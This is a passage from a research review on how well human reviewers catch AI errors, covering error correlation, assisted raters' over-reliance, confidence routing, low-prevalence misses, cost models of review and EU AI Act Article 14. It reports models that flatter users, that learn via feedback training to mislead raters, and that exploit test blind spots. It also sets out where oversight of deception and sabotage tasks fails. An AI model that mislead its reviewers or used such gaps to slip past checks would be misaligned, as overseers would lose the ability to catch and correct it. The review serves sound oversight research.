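If people are no more accurate than a model, a developer might prefer to have a second model check the first. To test what would be lost, Shi and colleagues compared the errors of Sonnet, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the unassisted human committees. They used φ, the correlation between two judges' records of right and wrong answers, which is 1 if the judges fail on exactly the same items and 0 if their failures are unrelated. The correlation was 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between humans and a model.

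The lower correlation meant that combining the answers could improve accuracy more. On the test items, an oracle that picked the correct answer whenever either source gave it would have scored 74.9% with the two models, and 78.1% to 79.1% with one model and the committee. Committees were slightly less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

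That supports keeping people involved, but only to a limited extent. Careless or random answers also lower the correlation, so some of the difference between 0.41 and 0.60 could be noise that no team could use. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and a different pair might have had less in common.

### What happened when people got help

The obvious way to help struggling raters is to show them the AI's answers. Xu and colleagues tried this on the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, since a sensible system would ask for human input on those. Raters saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, before giving their own. On the 122 such test items, individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

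Most of that gain came from accepting correct suggestions. Where the AI's main answer was right, raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where it was wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even when the AI was wrong, raters adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. The benefit also nearly disappeared when the researchers counted the majority answer for each item, with accuracy rising only from 35.2% to 38.5%.

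Shi and colleagues redesigned this kind of help to discourage deference. Their raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, without the model's confidence. Committee accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because two large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

Human accuracy is a weighted average of q1 (accuracy where the AI is right) and q0 (accuracy where it is wrong):

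human accuracy = (AI accuracy × q1) + (AI error rate × q0)

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and wrong on 34.7%. Putting in the committees' results gives:

- without help: (0.653 × 0.762) + (0.347 × 0.367) = 0.4976 + 0.1273, or 62.5%
- with three suggested answers: (0.653 × 0.835) + (0.347 × 0.206) = 0.5453 + 0.0715, or 61.7%

Across the 3,957 items, the committees with help got about 190 more answers right where Sonnet was already right, and about 220 fewer right where Sonnet was wrong. The extra right answers don't help a system that already has Sonnet's answer, but the lost ones were 44% of the corrections people could have supplied, and losing them lowers the oracle's score from 78% to about 72%.

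The second kind of help, in which Gemini broke the question into parts, raised committee accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%. But q0 fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while q1 rose by 11.5 points. Anyone who judged this help only by accuracy, the usual measure, would have adopted it despite the fall in q0.

Average accuracy becomes a worse guide as the AI improves, because the AI's errors make up less of the average. A one-point gain in q1 offsets a loss of nearly two points in q0 when the AI is right 65% of the time, and a loss of 19 points when it is right 95% of the time. A developer could therefore see its reviewers' average accuracy rise even as they came to miss almost all of the AI's errors.

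Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. On unsafe robot plans described in detail, committees without help were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who saw three answers and 84.9% for those who worked through parts of the question. Listing alternatives also did little to help raters reject a wrong top answer. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on the questions about preferred replies.

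These comparisons do not prove that the help caused the change. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed. But we would expect a less capable group to do worse on all kinds of items, and these groups did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. That pattern fits over-reliance much better. Web access also complicates the results on two datasets, because the AI that set the benchmark could search the web and the AI that gave advice could not. On one of these datasets, a set of factual questions, accuracy with three suggested answers was 26.3 points lower than without help.

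### How the question about deception got lost

Breaking a problem into parts is a popular idea in scalable oversight because a person may be able to check each part of something too complicated to check whole. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each item into subtasks, about nine on average, and answer them all. If its confidence in an answer was below 0.8, it passed that subtask to the human rater. It then combined all the answers into a final one.

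The method worked reasonably well for questions that are a chain of smaller questions. On a set of factual questions, many of which required looking up several facts in turn, accuracy was 55% with the method and 45% without it, though this is based on only 20 items. But on the 17 deception items in the low-confidence set, every final answer was wrong.

GPT-5-mini had divided up the subject matter of the transcripts instead of the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, a tutor tried to get a student to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening, and the model produced ten subtasks about matters such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and the 14 subtasks dealt with spreadsheet columns and payment checks. The model answered all 14 with high confidence and sent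 none to a person. No subtask in either case covered whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious.

So the human rater never saw the question that mattered. More careful answers to the subtasks would not have helped, because the rater could check every fact about weeds correctly and still learn nothing about the link. A score of zero on yes-or-no questions, when guessing would get about half right, suggests that the final answers did not address the question at all.

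Shi and colleagues tried to fix this by making the model state the overall goal and explain how each subtask served it. Their version did not collapse on deception, but it left people with little to do except review the model's reasoning one piece at a time. On the questions about culture, the model filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks in advance, and raters had no blank subtasks to complete in 86.5% of sessions.

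### Why confidence does not find the errors

Routing avoids this influence by keeping the two answers separate, but it needs a signal for choosing between them, usually the AI's confidence. Jain and colleagues used routing to outperform both humans alone and AI alone on a fact-checking task.

It helped Xu and colleagues much less. Their best rule scored 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the AI alone, whereas perfect routing would have added 8.9 points. The study was too small to establish even that gain, since an experiment of its size would detect a true improvement of 0.4 points only about 5% of the time. But the shortfall from perfect routing is far too large to be due to chance.

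This is because the rule sent people just 9 of the 85 cases that only the humans got right. In the other 76, the AI's average confidence was 70%, well above the cut-off, so the system kept the AI's wrong answer. Even the best cut-off, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the score only to 69.5%. Sending more cases to people would include more of the AI's errors, but also many cases that the AI got right and people will get wrong.

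A router needs the AI to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It ranges from 0.5 for a useless signal to 1 for a perfect one. On the deception transcripts, Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of estimating GPT-5-mini's confidence, and all scored about 0.5.

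Better calibration cannot fix confidence scores that fail to separate a model's correct judgements from its mistakes. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on every transcript and is right on 60% of them. Lowering every score to 60% would make its confidence accurate on average, but wouldn't help identify which transcripts it had misjudged.

Shi and colleagues searched more widely, testing 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-AI pairing. For each combination they took whichever routing rule did best on the test items, which inflates the results. Even so, these rules scored on average 0.3 points lower than the better of the human and the AI alone. Some combinations did help. Across all the test items, the best rule for routing between Sonnet and unassisted committees scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for the oracle.

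The models' confidence was somewhat informative in this study, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's, but it failed where the models were consistently wrong. One rule measured confidence by asking the model the same question five times and counting how often the answers agreed. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where the committee was right, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer in all 39. Another rule, fitted to Gemini's results, chose the AI on every item and so missed all 418 available human corrections.

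Routing questions by their content did not solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues had a language model assign each item to a person or the AI, using written guidance on which kinds of question suit people. Two versions of this router and the rule based on repeated answers all missed the same 59% of available human corrections on the three datasets about deception, sabotage and unsafe tasks. On the other five datasets, they jointly missed only 3% to 4%. The guidance partly explains the difference, because it was based on the earlier study's results and assigned most transcripts of suspicious agents to the AI.

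A model's confidence is usually a poor guide to its errors when it lacks a fact and nothing signals the gap. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) illustrates this with questions that depend on a special definition the model has not seen. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, three confidence signals had AUROCs of about 0.62. These fell to between 0.46 and 0.56 when the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning, presumably because the ordinary meaning seemed to fit. For another system in the study, confidence became a good guide to errors once the researchers supplied the definition.

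Human confidence is not an obvious substitute for model confidence. In the study by Shi and colleagues, agreement among the committee members had an AUROC of 0.64, lower than that of either model's stated confidence. In the *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) experiment, 36 people overseeing AI coding agents were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal.

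Signals inside the models may work better. Shi and colleagues trained an add-on to a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to predict from its reasoning and answer whether it was correct. On SHADE-Arena, where the model often gave the same answer five times out of five, the add-on reached an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for counting repeated answers. But across all eight datasets, routing with this method or any of the others they tried on Qwen did not consistently beat the better of the human and the AI.

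## Why do people miss the errors that matter?

People miss an AI's errors partly because the cases it gets wrong are also hard for them, and partly because they see its answer before forming their own. Checking also takes effort, errors are often rare, and training on human approval tends to leave behind the errors people overlook. Designers have the most control over the order in which reviewers see information and the effort that checking takes. Rare errors and the effects of training on approval are harder to deal with, because a better model makes fewer errors and the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

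### Hard cases are often hard for both

Shi and colleagues found that people and models made many of the same errors, though two models had more errors in common than a person and a model did. Shared errors do more harm when the reviewer doesn't know how good the AI is.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who has made forecasts and now sees the AI's. She can easily compare the AI's forecasts with her own, but she doesn't know how closely they track the truth. For example, a scientist can ask a model to predict the results of a thousand experiments but can run only a few of them. Byun and Wilder ask when such a person can use the AI's forecasts and be guaranteed to do better than if she ignored them.

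The answer depends on covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities move together. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that she considers possible, and γ the highest covariance between her errors and the AI's. Let *n* be the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise. A guaranteed gain exists only if:

γ < δ × *n*

If the person's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or move in opposite directions, any AI with some minimum connection to the truth passes this test. If the errors move together, the AI passes only if it is good enough or the person is noisy enough. With δ at 0.5, the shared error γ must be below 0.2 for a person whose noise *n* is 0.4, and below 0.05 for a more reliable person whose *n* is 0.1. A skilled overseer can therefore safely use the AI's advice only if they share less error with it than an unskilled overseer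 could. An overseer who knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth would benefit from any new information in them.

Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The 0.96 figure probably overstates the problem, because when an event surprises everyone, all forecasters err in the same direction, however differently they reasoned. The human forecasts were also very poor. Their average squared error was 0.514, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25.

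Asking the models to think differently from people didn't reliably help. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. In that one, the prompt was to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments, and combining the model's forecasts with the human ones gave an error about 6% lower than the best use of the human forecasts alone.

### Counting the same evidence twice

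People can also fail to notice that they and the AI share evidence, a mistake economists call *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out its consequences.

One of their examples concerns a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Based on one flag alone, a patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83%. But if the AI always agrees with the doctor because both are reading the same X-ray, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flags as independent will believe it is 83%.

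The general model measures overlap by λ, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. It measures skill by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the noise in a judgement. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the person's and τ_A the AI's. The expected squared errors are:

- person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- person who sees the AI's answer and ignores the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

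The last term is the penalty for overlap. It is zero if the two share no information. Setting τ₀ and τ_H to 1 gives these thresholds for the AI's precision:

| Overlap (λ) | AI improves the person's decisions above | AI alone beats the assisted person above |
|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 0 | 2.56 |
| **67%** | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| **80%** | 1.20 | 0.95 |

Complementarity exists only while the AI's precision lies between the two thresholds, so the AI must become good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. At 25% overlap, even a weak AI helps, and the team outperforms the AI alone until the AI is more than two and a half times as precise as the person. At 67%, a weak AI makes the person worse, and the useful range is narrow. At 80%, there is no useful range, because the AI alone is already better by the time its advice helps.

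Amin and colleagues conclude that replacement is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Their model is stylized, and they have not tested it on experimental data. In the model, the AI's precision stops rising once it has used all the information it can reach, which may happen before it passes the threshold for replacement. A person who correctly accounted for the overlap between the AI's information and their own would also always add something. It could therefore help to give reviewers information the AI lacks, or an interface that separates the AI's new evidence from what they already know. Neither would help when the reviewer and the AI are both wrong because they lack the same fact.

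### Seeing the answer first

An *anchor* is a number or answer that pulls later judgements towards itself. In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants estimated quantities after seeing an anchor and some background information. When the anchor came first, their estimates moved on average about half the way from the anchor to the true value. When the background came first, their estimates moved about two-thirds of the way. The anchors were not AI advice, but a reviewer who sees the AI's answer before the rest of the case is in a similar position to the participants who saw the anchor first.

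Automation bias can add to anchoring, because people may stop looking for evidence against a machine's advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

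*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so expertise helped, but even experts followed many bad suggestions. Because these figures only compare good advice with bad, part of the gap may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice hurting. A study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include a baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below it.

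Training people about AI does not seem to be enough for them to catch its serious errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for one group, and those physicians did significantly worse. The physicians were free to ignore the model, so the effect can occur even when no employer requires people to use it.

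Explanations can lead people to accept an AI's wrong answers, though in principle they could expose the errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2024) found a similar problem when 80 participants checked factual claims. Those who read explanations from an early version of ChatGPT were faster than those who used a search engine and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

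Both studies used models that are now old, but newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In the 2026 experiments on safety-related tasks, raters also adopted wrong answers that came with short explanations. Fluent writing might make this worse by conveying more confidence than an answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed did not test directly.

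Some evidence points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real consultations that compared the notes of physicians who did and did not have a chatbot's help. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also be similar if physicians had mostly ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not show how they would have responded to a serious error.

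The point at which people see a computer's advice is one of the easier things to change. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), participants searched mammograms either with computer-generated marks already on them or before the marks appeared. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall without raising more false alarms.

### When checking isn't worth the effort

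A reviewer who approves an output without checking it may be making a sensible choice. Suppose an output is wrong with probability *e*, a check would find the error with probability *d*, a missed error costs the reviewer *L*, and the check costs *c*. Checking is worthwhile if:

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

A reviewer who spends less time checking a better model is not necessarily careless. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a check finds half of the errors, and each missed error takes an hour to repair, then a check saves three minutes on average and is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, the same check saves 18 seconds on average.

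Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this way of thinking in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often they accepted a wrong suggestion depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much they could earn. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the suggestion much easier to check.

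This helps account for the disappointing results with explanations. Anyone can see whether a line drawn through a maze is blocked, but checking an argument for an answer to a law-school question may take as much work as answering the question. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more to AI outputs that are harder to verify.

Even a poor AI can be useful if its answers are quick to check. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for a letter T among many Ls, with boxes that supposedly marked where a model had found it. The boxes improved detection even when they were correct only half of the time. A box directs attention to one place, so a person can confirm a correct one at a glance, but after rejecting a wrong one they still have to search the rest of the image.

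Saving effort is only part of the explanation, because people also overrule AI systems when following them would be easier and more accurate. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) told participants that a face-recognition system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. The system made no errors in their experiment, yet no participant matched its score.

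As models improve, the error rate *e* falls and each check is less likely to find anything. The effort of checking, *c*, may also rise because, as Shi and colleagues note, each generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs. Higher stakes give reviewers more reason to check, but only if the reviewers feel those stakes. A reviewer who is paid per case loses potential earnings with every check, while a missed error usually harms someone else. Employers can change that by paying reviewers differently or giving them more time, and tools that make checking easier can lower *c*.

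### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar difference among specialists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed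 12% of the cancers. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic, so at least those 7 were visible.

Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the result, because doctors should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

Signal detection theory distinguishes two possible reasons for missing more targets. People may be less able to tell targets from other things (lower *sensitivity*, *d*′), or they may demand more evidence before reporting one (a higher *criterion*, *c*). The formulas are:

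- *d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- *c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. In the laboratory session, the radiologists had an 88% hit rate and a 27% false-alarm rate, which gives a criterion of −0.28. In the clinic, the rates were 70% and 20%, which gives a criterion of 0.16, so the radiologists demanded more evidence there. Their sensitivity also appears to have fallen, from 1.8 to 1.4, but the clinic figures pool 14 people who each saw only about eight of the cases.

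Across many experiments, the change is mostly in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found a very large average shift in criterion, 1.80 standard deviations, and no clear change in sensitivity. Small studies reported the biggest shifts, so the true average may be lower.

Demanding more evidence for rare events is often reasonable. If a share *p* of cases are targets, someone who wants to be right as often as possible should report a target only when the evidence favours it by more than (1 − *p*)/*p* to 1. This threshold is 1 to 1 when half of the cases are targets, and 99 to 1 when 1% are. But a missed act of sabotage may be far worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold at 1% prevalence should fall back to 1 to 1. People seem to raise their threshold when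 targets are rare without fully adjusting it for how much worse a miss would be.

Adding reviewers may not help, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and the majority vote of seven people missed even more. If each person is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability:

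*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

This is higher than *p* when *p* is above one half and lower when *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.489, it is about 0.484. The loss is small, but an organization that pays for extra reviewers expects a gain.

The effect can be much larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a mobile game about airport screening in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

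Mueller and colleagues ran one of the more realistic tests with AI output. Participants compared 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed two different people. They judged each pair alone, then saw the system's result and judged again. Some saw a similarity score, and others saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved equally at telling matches from mismatches, but people who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match", which made them more likely to miss pairs showing two different people. Early in the experiment, even their unaided first judgements shifted towards "match". The system was always right, so the study does not show how well people catch its errors.

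The drift suggests one way AI could worsen the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in criterion when people received feedback after every case, presumably because they kept learning that there was nothing to find. People who review AI output often get no such feedback, which might protect them. But Mueller and colleagues' results suggest that a stream of AI verdicts that everything is fine could have the same effect.

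These experiments used images, and people reading agent transcripts may behave differently. If the effect carries over, it will grow as models improve and their errors become rarer, because Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts when targets became rarer. The effect has been hard to remove even in the laboratory. Of the seven remedies that *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

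### Training on what people approve

Reviewers' mistakes can also shape the next model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more outputs like the ones those people preferred. If people notice some errors more easily than others, training will remove the noticeable ones faster.

Training can make a model's remaining errors harder to catch, even if the model has no intention to deceive. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55 in total. If training stopped the model from making the errors they caught, 5 obvious and 40 subtle ones would remain. The model would make fewer than half as many errors, but reviewers with the same skill would catch only 28% of them.

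Wen and colleagues (2024) reported a stronger version of this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on human-style feedback, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems.

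That result now looks less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported bugs that made the training unrealistic and its reward easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. They questioned whether this study had shown that training on approval leads models to mislead people, but did not dispute that it creates an incentive to do so.

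In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which appeared to have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in early tests seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The case shows that training on user approval can reward behaviour the developer does not want, although flattery is not the same as a hidden factual error.

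The low-prevalence effect can enter training in the same way. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, then trained image-recognition models on the labels. Only 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these images when half of the practice images with known answers showed cancerous cells, and when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Correcting the pooled probabilities for the remaining bias improved the labels further, and models trained on the improved labels were more accurate.

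Developers can avoid human blind spots more directly where a computer can check the result, as when code has to pass a set of tests. But training then rewards the model for exploiting whatever the tests miss, so the tests' blind spots matter instead of the reviewer's. Where no such check exists, the errors that survive training will tend to be ones the human raters could not see, and reviewers with similar training and tools will probably miss them too.

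## When does a person who checks each output make a system safer?

A person who checks every output makes a system safer if the errors they catch would have done more harm than the mistakes they add. A better AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that the reviewer might wrongly change, so a reviewer who made one model safer can make the next one less safe. Review can still be worthwhile when a missed error would be catastrophic, or when the reviewer can stop an output without having to replace it. Laws on human oversight seldom require evidence that either condition holds. Some companies also now produce more AI output than their staff have time to read.

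### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. The AI is wrong on a share 1 − *a* of outputs, and the reviewer corrects a share q0 of those. It is right on a share *a*, and the reviewer wrongly replaces a share 1 − q1 of those. Suppose a missed error costs *c* times as much as a wrong override. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, review pays if:

*c* × (1 − *a*) × q0 > *a* × (1 − q1)

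Suppose a hypothetical reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, corrects 30% of the AI's errors and leaves 97% of its correct answers alone. In the studies of AI behaviour, groups of lay people also corrected about 30% of the errors, but they did much worse than 97% on the answers the AI got right.

| AI accuracy | Errors fixed | Errors created | Accuracy after review | Break-even *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
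| **90%** | 30 | 27 | 90.3% | 0.9 |
| **95%** | 15 | 28.5 | 93.7% | 1.9 |
| **99%** | 3 | 29.7 | 96.3% | 9.9 |
| **99.9%** | 0.3 | 30 | 96.9% | 99.9 |

The reviewer is slightly useful when the system is 90% accurate. When the system is 99% accurate, the reviewer fixes 3 errors and creates about 30, so review helps only if a missed error is about ten times as harmful as a wrong override.

Rearranging the condition shows where the tenfold figure comes from:

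*a* / (1 − *a*) < *c* × q0 / (1 − q1)

The left side is the odds that the AI is right. On the right, q0 / (1 − q1) is the reviewer's chance of correcting a wrong answer divided by their chance of spoiling a right one, which is ten here. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, review improves safety only while the AI's odds of being right are below 10 to 1, an accuracy of about 91%. At 99% accuracy the odds are 99 to 1, so review helps only if a missed error is more than 9.9 times as harmful as a spoiled right answer.

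So a company cannot test its reviewers once and assume they will keep helping. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the reviewer in the example would fix 45 errors and create about 26, leaving about 19 fewer errors overall. If the company then upgraded to a model with 99% accuracy and kept the same procedure, the reviewer would create most of the errors in the final output.

A human-AI team that is less accurate than the AI alone may still be worth having. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time, and a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a wrong override. If a reviewer catches three errors per 1,000 outputs but makes 30 wrong overrides, the catches prevent as much harm as 300 wrong overrides would cause. The net benefit equals the harm of about 270 wrong overrides, so review is worthwhile if the burden of each check is less than about a quarter of the harm from one wrong override.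 The experiments in which teams scored below the AI are therefore not enough to decide whether to keep a reviewer where some errors are catastrophic.

A reviewer can make a system safer without making it safe enough. In the same example, seven of the ten errors still get through. If even one of those would be unacceptable, the system isn't safe enough to use, even with this reviewer.

### Which errors does the reviewer catch?

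The cost ratio *c* has to describe the errors the reviewer catches, which may be milder than the average error. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs. Nine are minor and each does one unit of harm, the same as a wrong override. The other is severe and does 100 units. A reviewer who catches 30% of each kind prevents about 33 units of harm on average and causes about 30 through wrong overrides, so review slightly reduces total harm. A reviewer who catches three of the minor errors and never the severe one also has a q0 of 30%, but prevents only 3 units of harm while causing the same 30.

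The worst AI errors may be the hardest to see, especially if an AI is trying to hide them. An organization that justifies human review as a guard against catastrophic errors should therefore measure how often its reviewers catch errors of that kind, rather than rely on their record with ordinary mistakes.

Wrongly overriding the AI can also be more dangerous than wrongly accepting its output. If the AI correctly warns that a patient has sepsis or that another program is stealing data, a reviewer who dismisses the warning allows the harm the system was meant to prevent. In such cases *c* may be below 1, and it may make sense to let people add warnings but not cancel them.

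q0 and q1 will also change as the AI improves, because people tend to demand more evidence before reporting something rare. This caution limits the damage a reviewer does but removes most of the benefit. Suppose the reviewer of the 99% accurate AI becomes cautious enough to spoil only 0.3% of correct answers instead of 3%. If their sensitivity (as defined in signal detection theory) stays the same, they will correct about 8% of the AI's errors instead of 30%. In 1,000 outputs, they will fix about one error and create about three. Accuracy hardly changes, so the review looks harmless, but the reviewer now leaves more than nine in ten of the AI's errors uncorrected.

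### Halting and escalating

A reviewer only has to notice that something is wrong to halt an action, but has to know the right answer to replace a wrong one. When many answers are possible, people may well notice more errors than they could correct. A mistaken halt also does less harm than a mistaken replacement, because it causes a delay instead of putting a wrong answer into effect.

Suppose the reviewer in the example halts the outputs they would otherwise have replaced, and each halt does a tenth as much harm as a wrong override. With a 99% accurate AI, they halt about 33 outputs in 1,000, three of which are errors. The delays together do as much harm as 3.3 wrong overrides, so review reduces total harm once a missed error is slightly worse than a wrong override. When the same reviewer had to replace the answers, a missed error had to be about ten times as bad as a wrong override for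 review to help.

A reviewer who can halt an agent makes the system safer only if halting leaves things in a safe state. An agent about to send an email can wait an hour, but stopping one halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may do more harm than letting it finish. The reviewer also has to act before the harm is done, which is difficult if the agent takes hundreds of steps a minute.

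Escalation sends the halted cases to a second person. In the example, that person would see about 33 cases, 9% of them wrong, instead of 1,000 cases with 1% wrong. With the same total hours, the second reviewer could spend about 30 times as long on each case.

The second reviewer still has to be better than the first to fix more answers than they spoil. An equally skilled reviewer who judged independently would, on average, fix 0.9 of the three flagged errors and spoil 0.9 of the 30 correct answers. Escalation is therefore a good way to reduce the harm from false alarms, but it cannot fix the seven errors that the first reviewer approved, because the second reviewer never sees them.

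The European Union's two-person rule for remote biometric identification instead lets either reviewer block a match. Two independent reviewers like the one above would stop 51% of false matches, up from 30%, but would also block about 6% of true matches, up from 3%. That is a sensible trade if arresting the wrong person is much worse than missing a suspect. The gain would be smaller if both reviewers made the same mistakes, as they might after seeing the same verdict from the system.

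### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives overseers powers that fit this analysis fairly well, but it doesn't require proof that they use them successfully. Overseers must be able to interpret an output correctly, override it and, as appropriate, interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organization that uses it. Outside biometric identification, the article doesn't require a person to approve each output.

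That flexibility is useful because requiring a person to approve every output could make an accurate system worse. The article also treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a system meets the Act's other requirements, which is a more modest role than making a bad system acceptable.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". Its weakness is that it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no limit on how many correct outputs they may wrongly override. A provider alone could hardly guarantee either figure, because both depend on the deployer's staff, their workload and the cases they see.

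The provision on automation bias has a similar gap. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but the trial of physicians trained in AI suggests that awareness may not change what people do. A warning on the screen might satisfy the wording without changing how anyone reviews a case. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, neglects how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce.

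More detailed rules may help. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), said that a European technical standard covering human oversight was still under development. The Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but the law firm Hogan Lovells reported in 2026 that guidance on providers' and deployers' obligations would come later.

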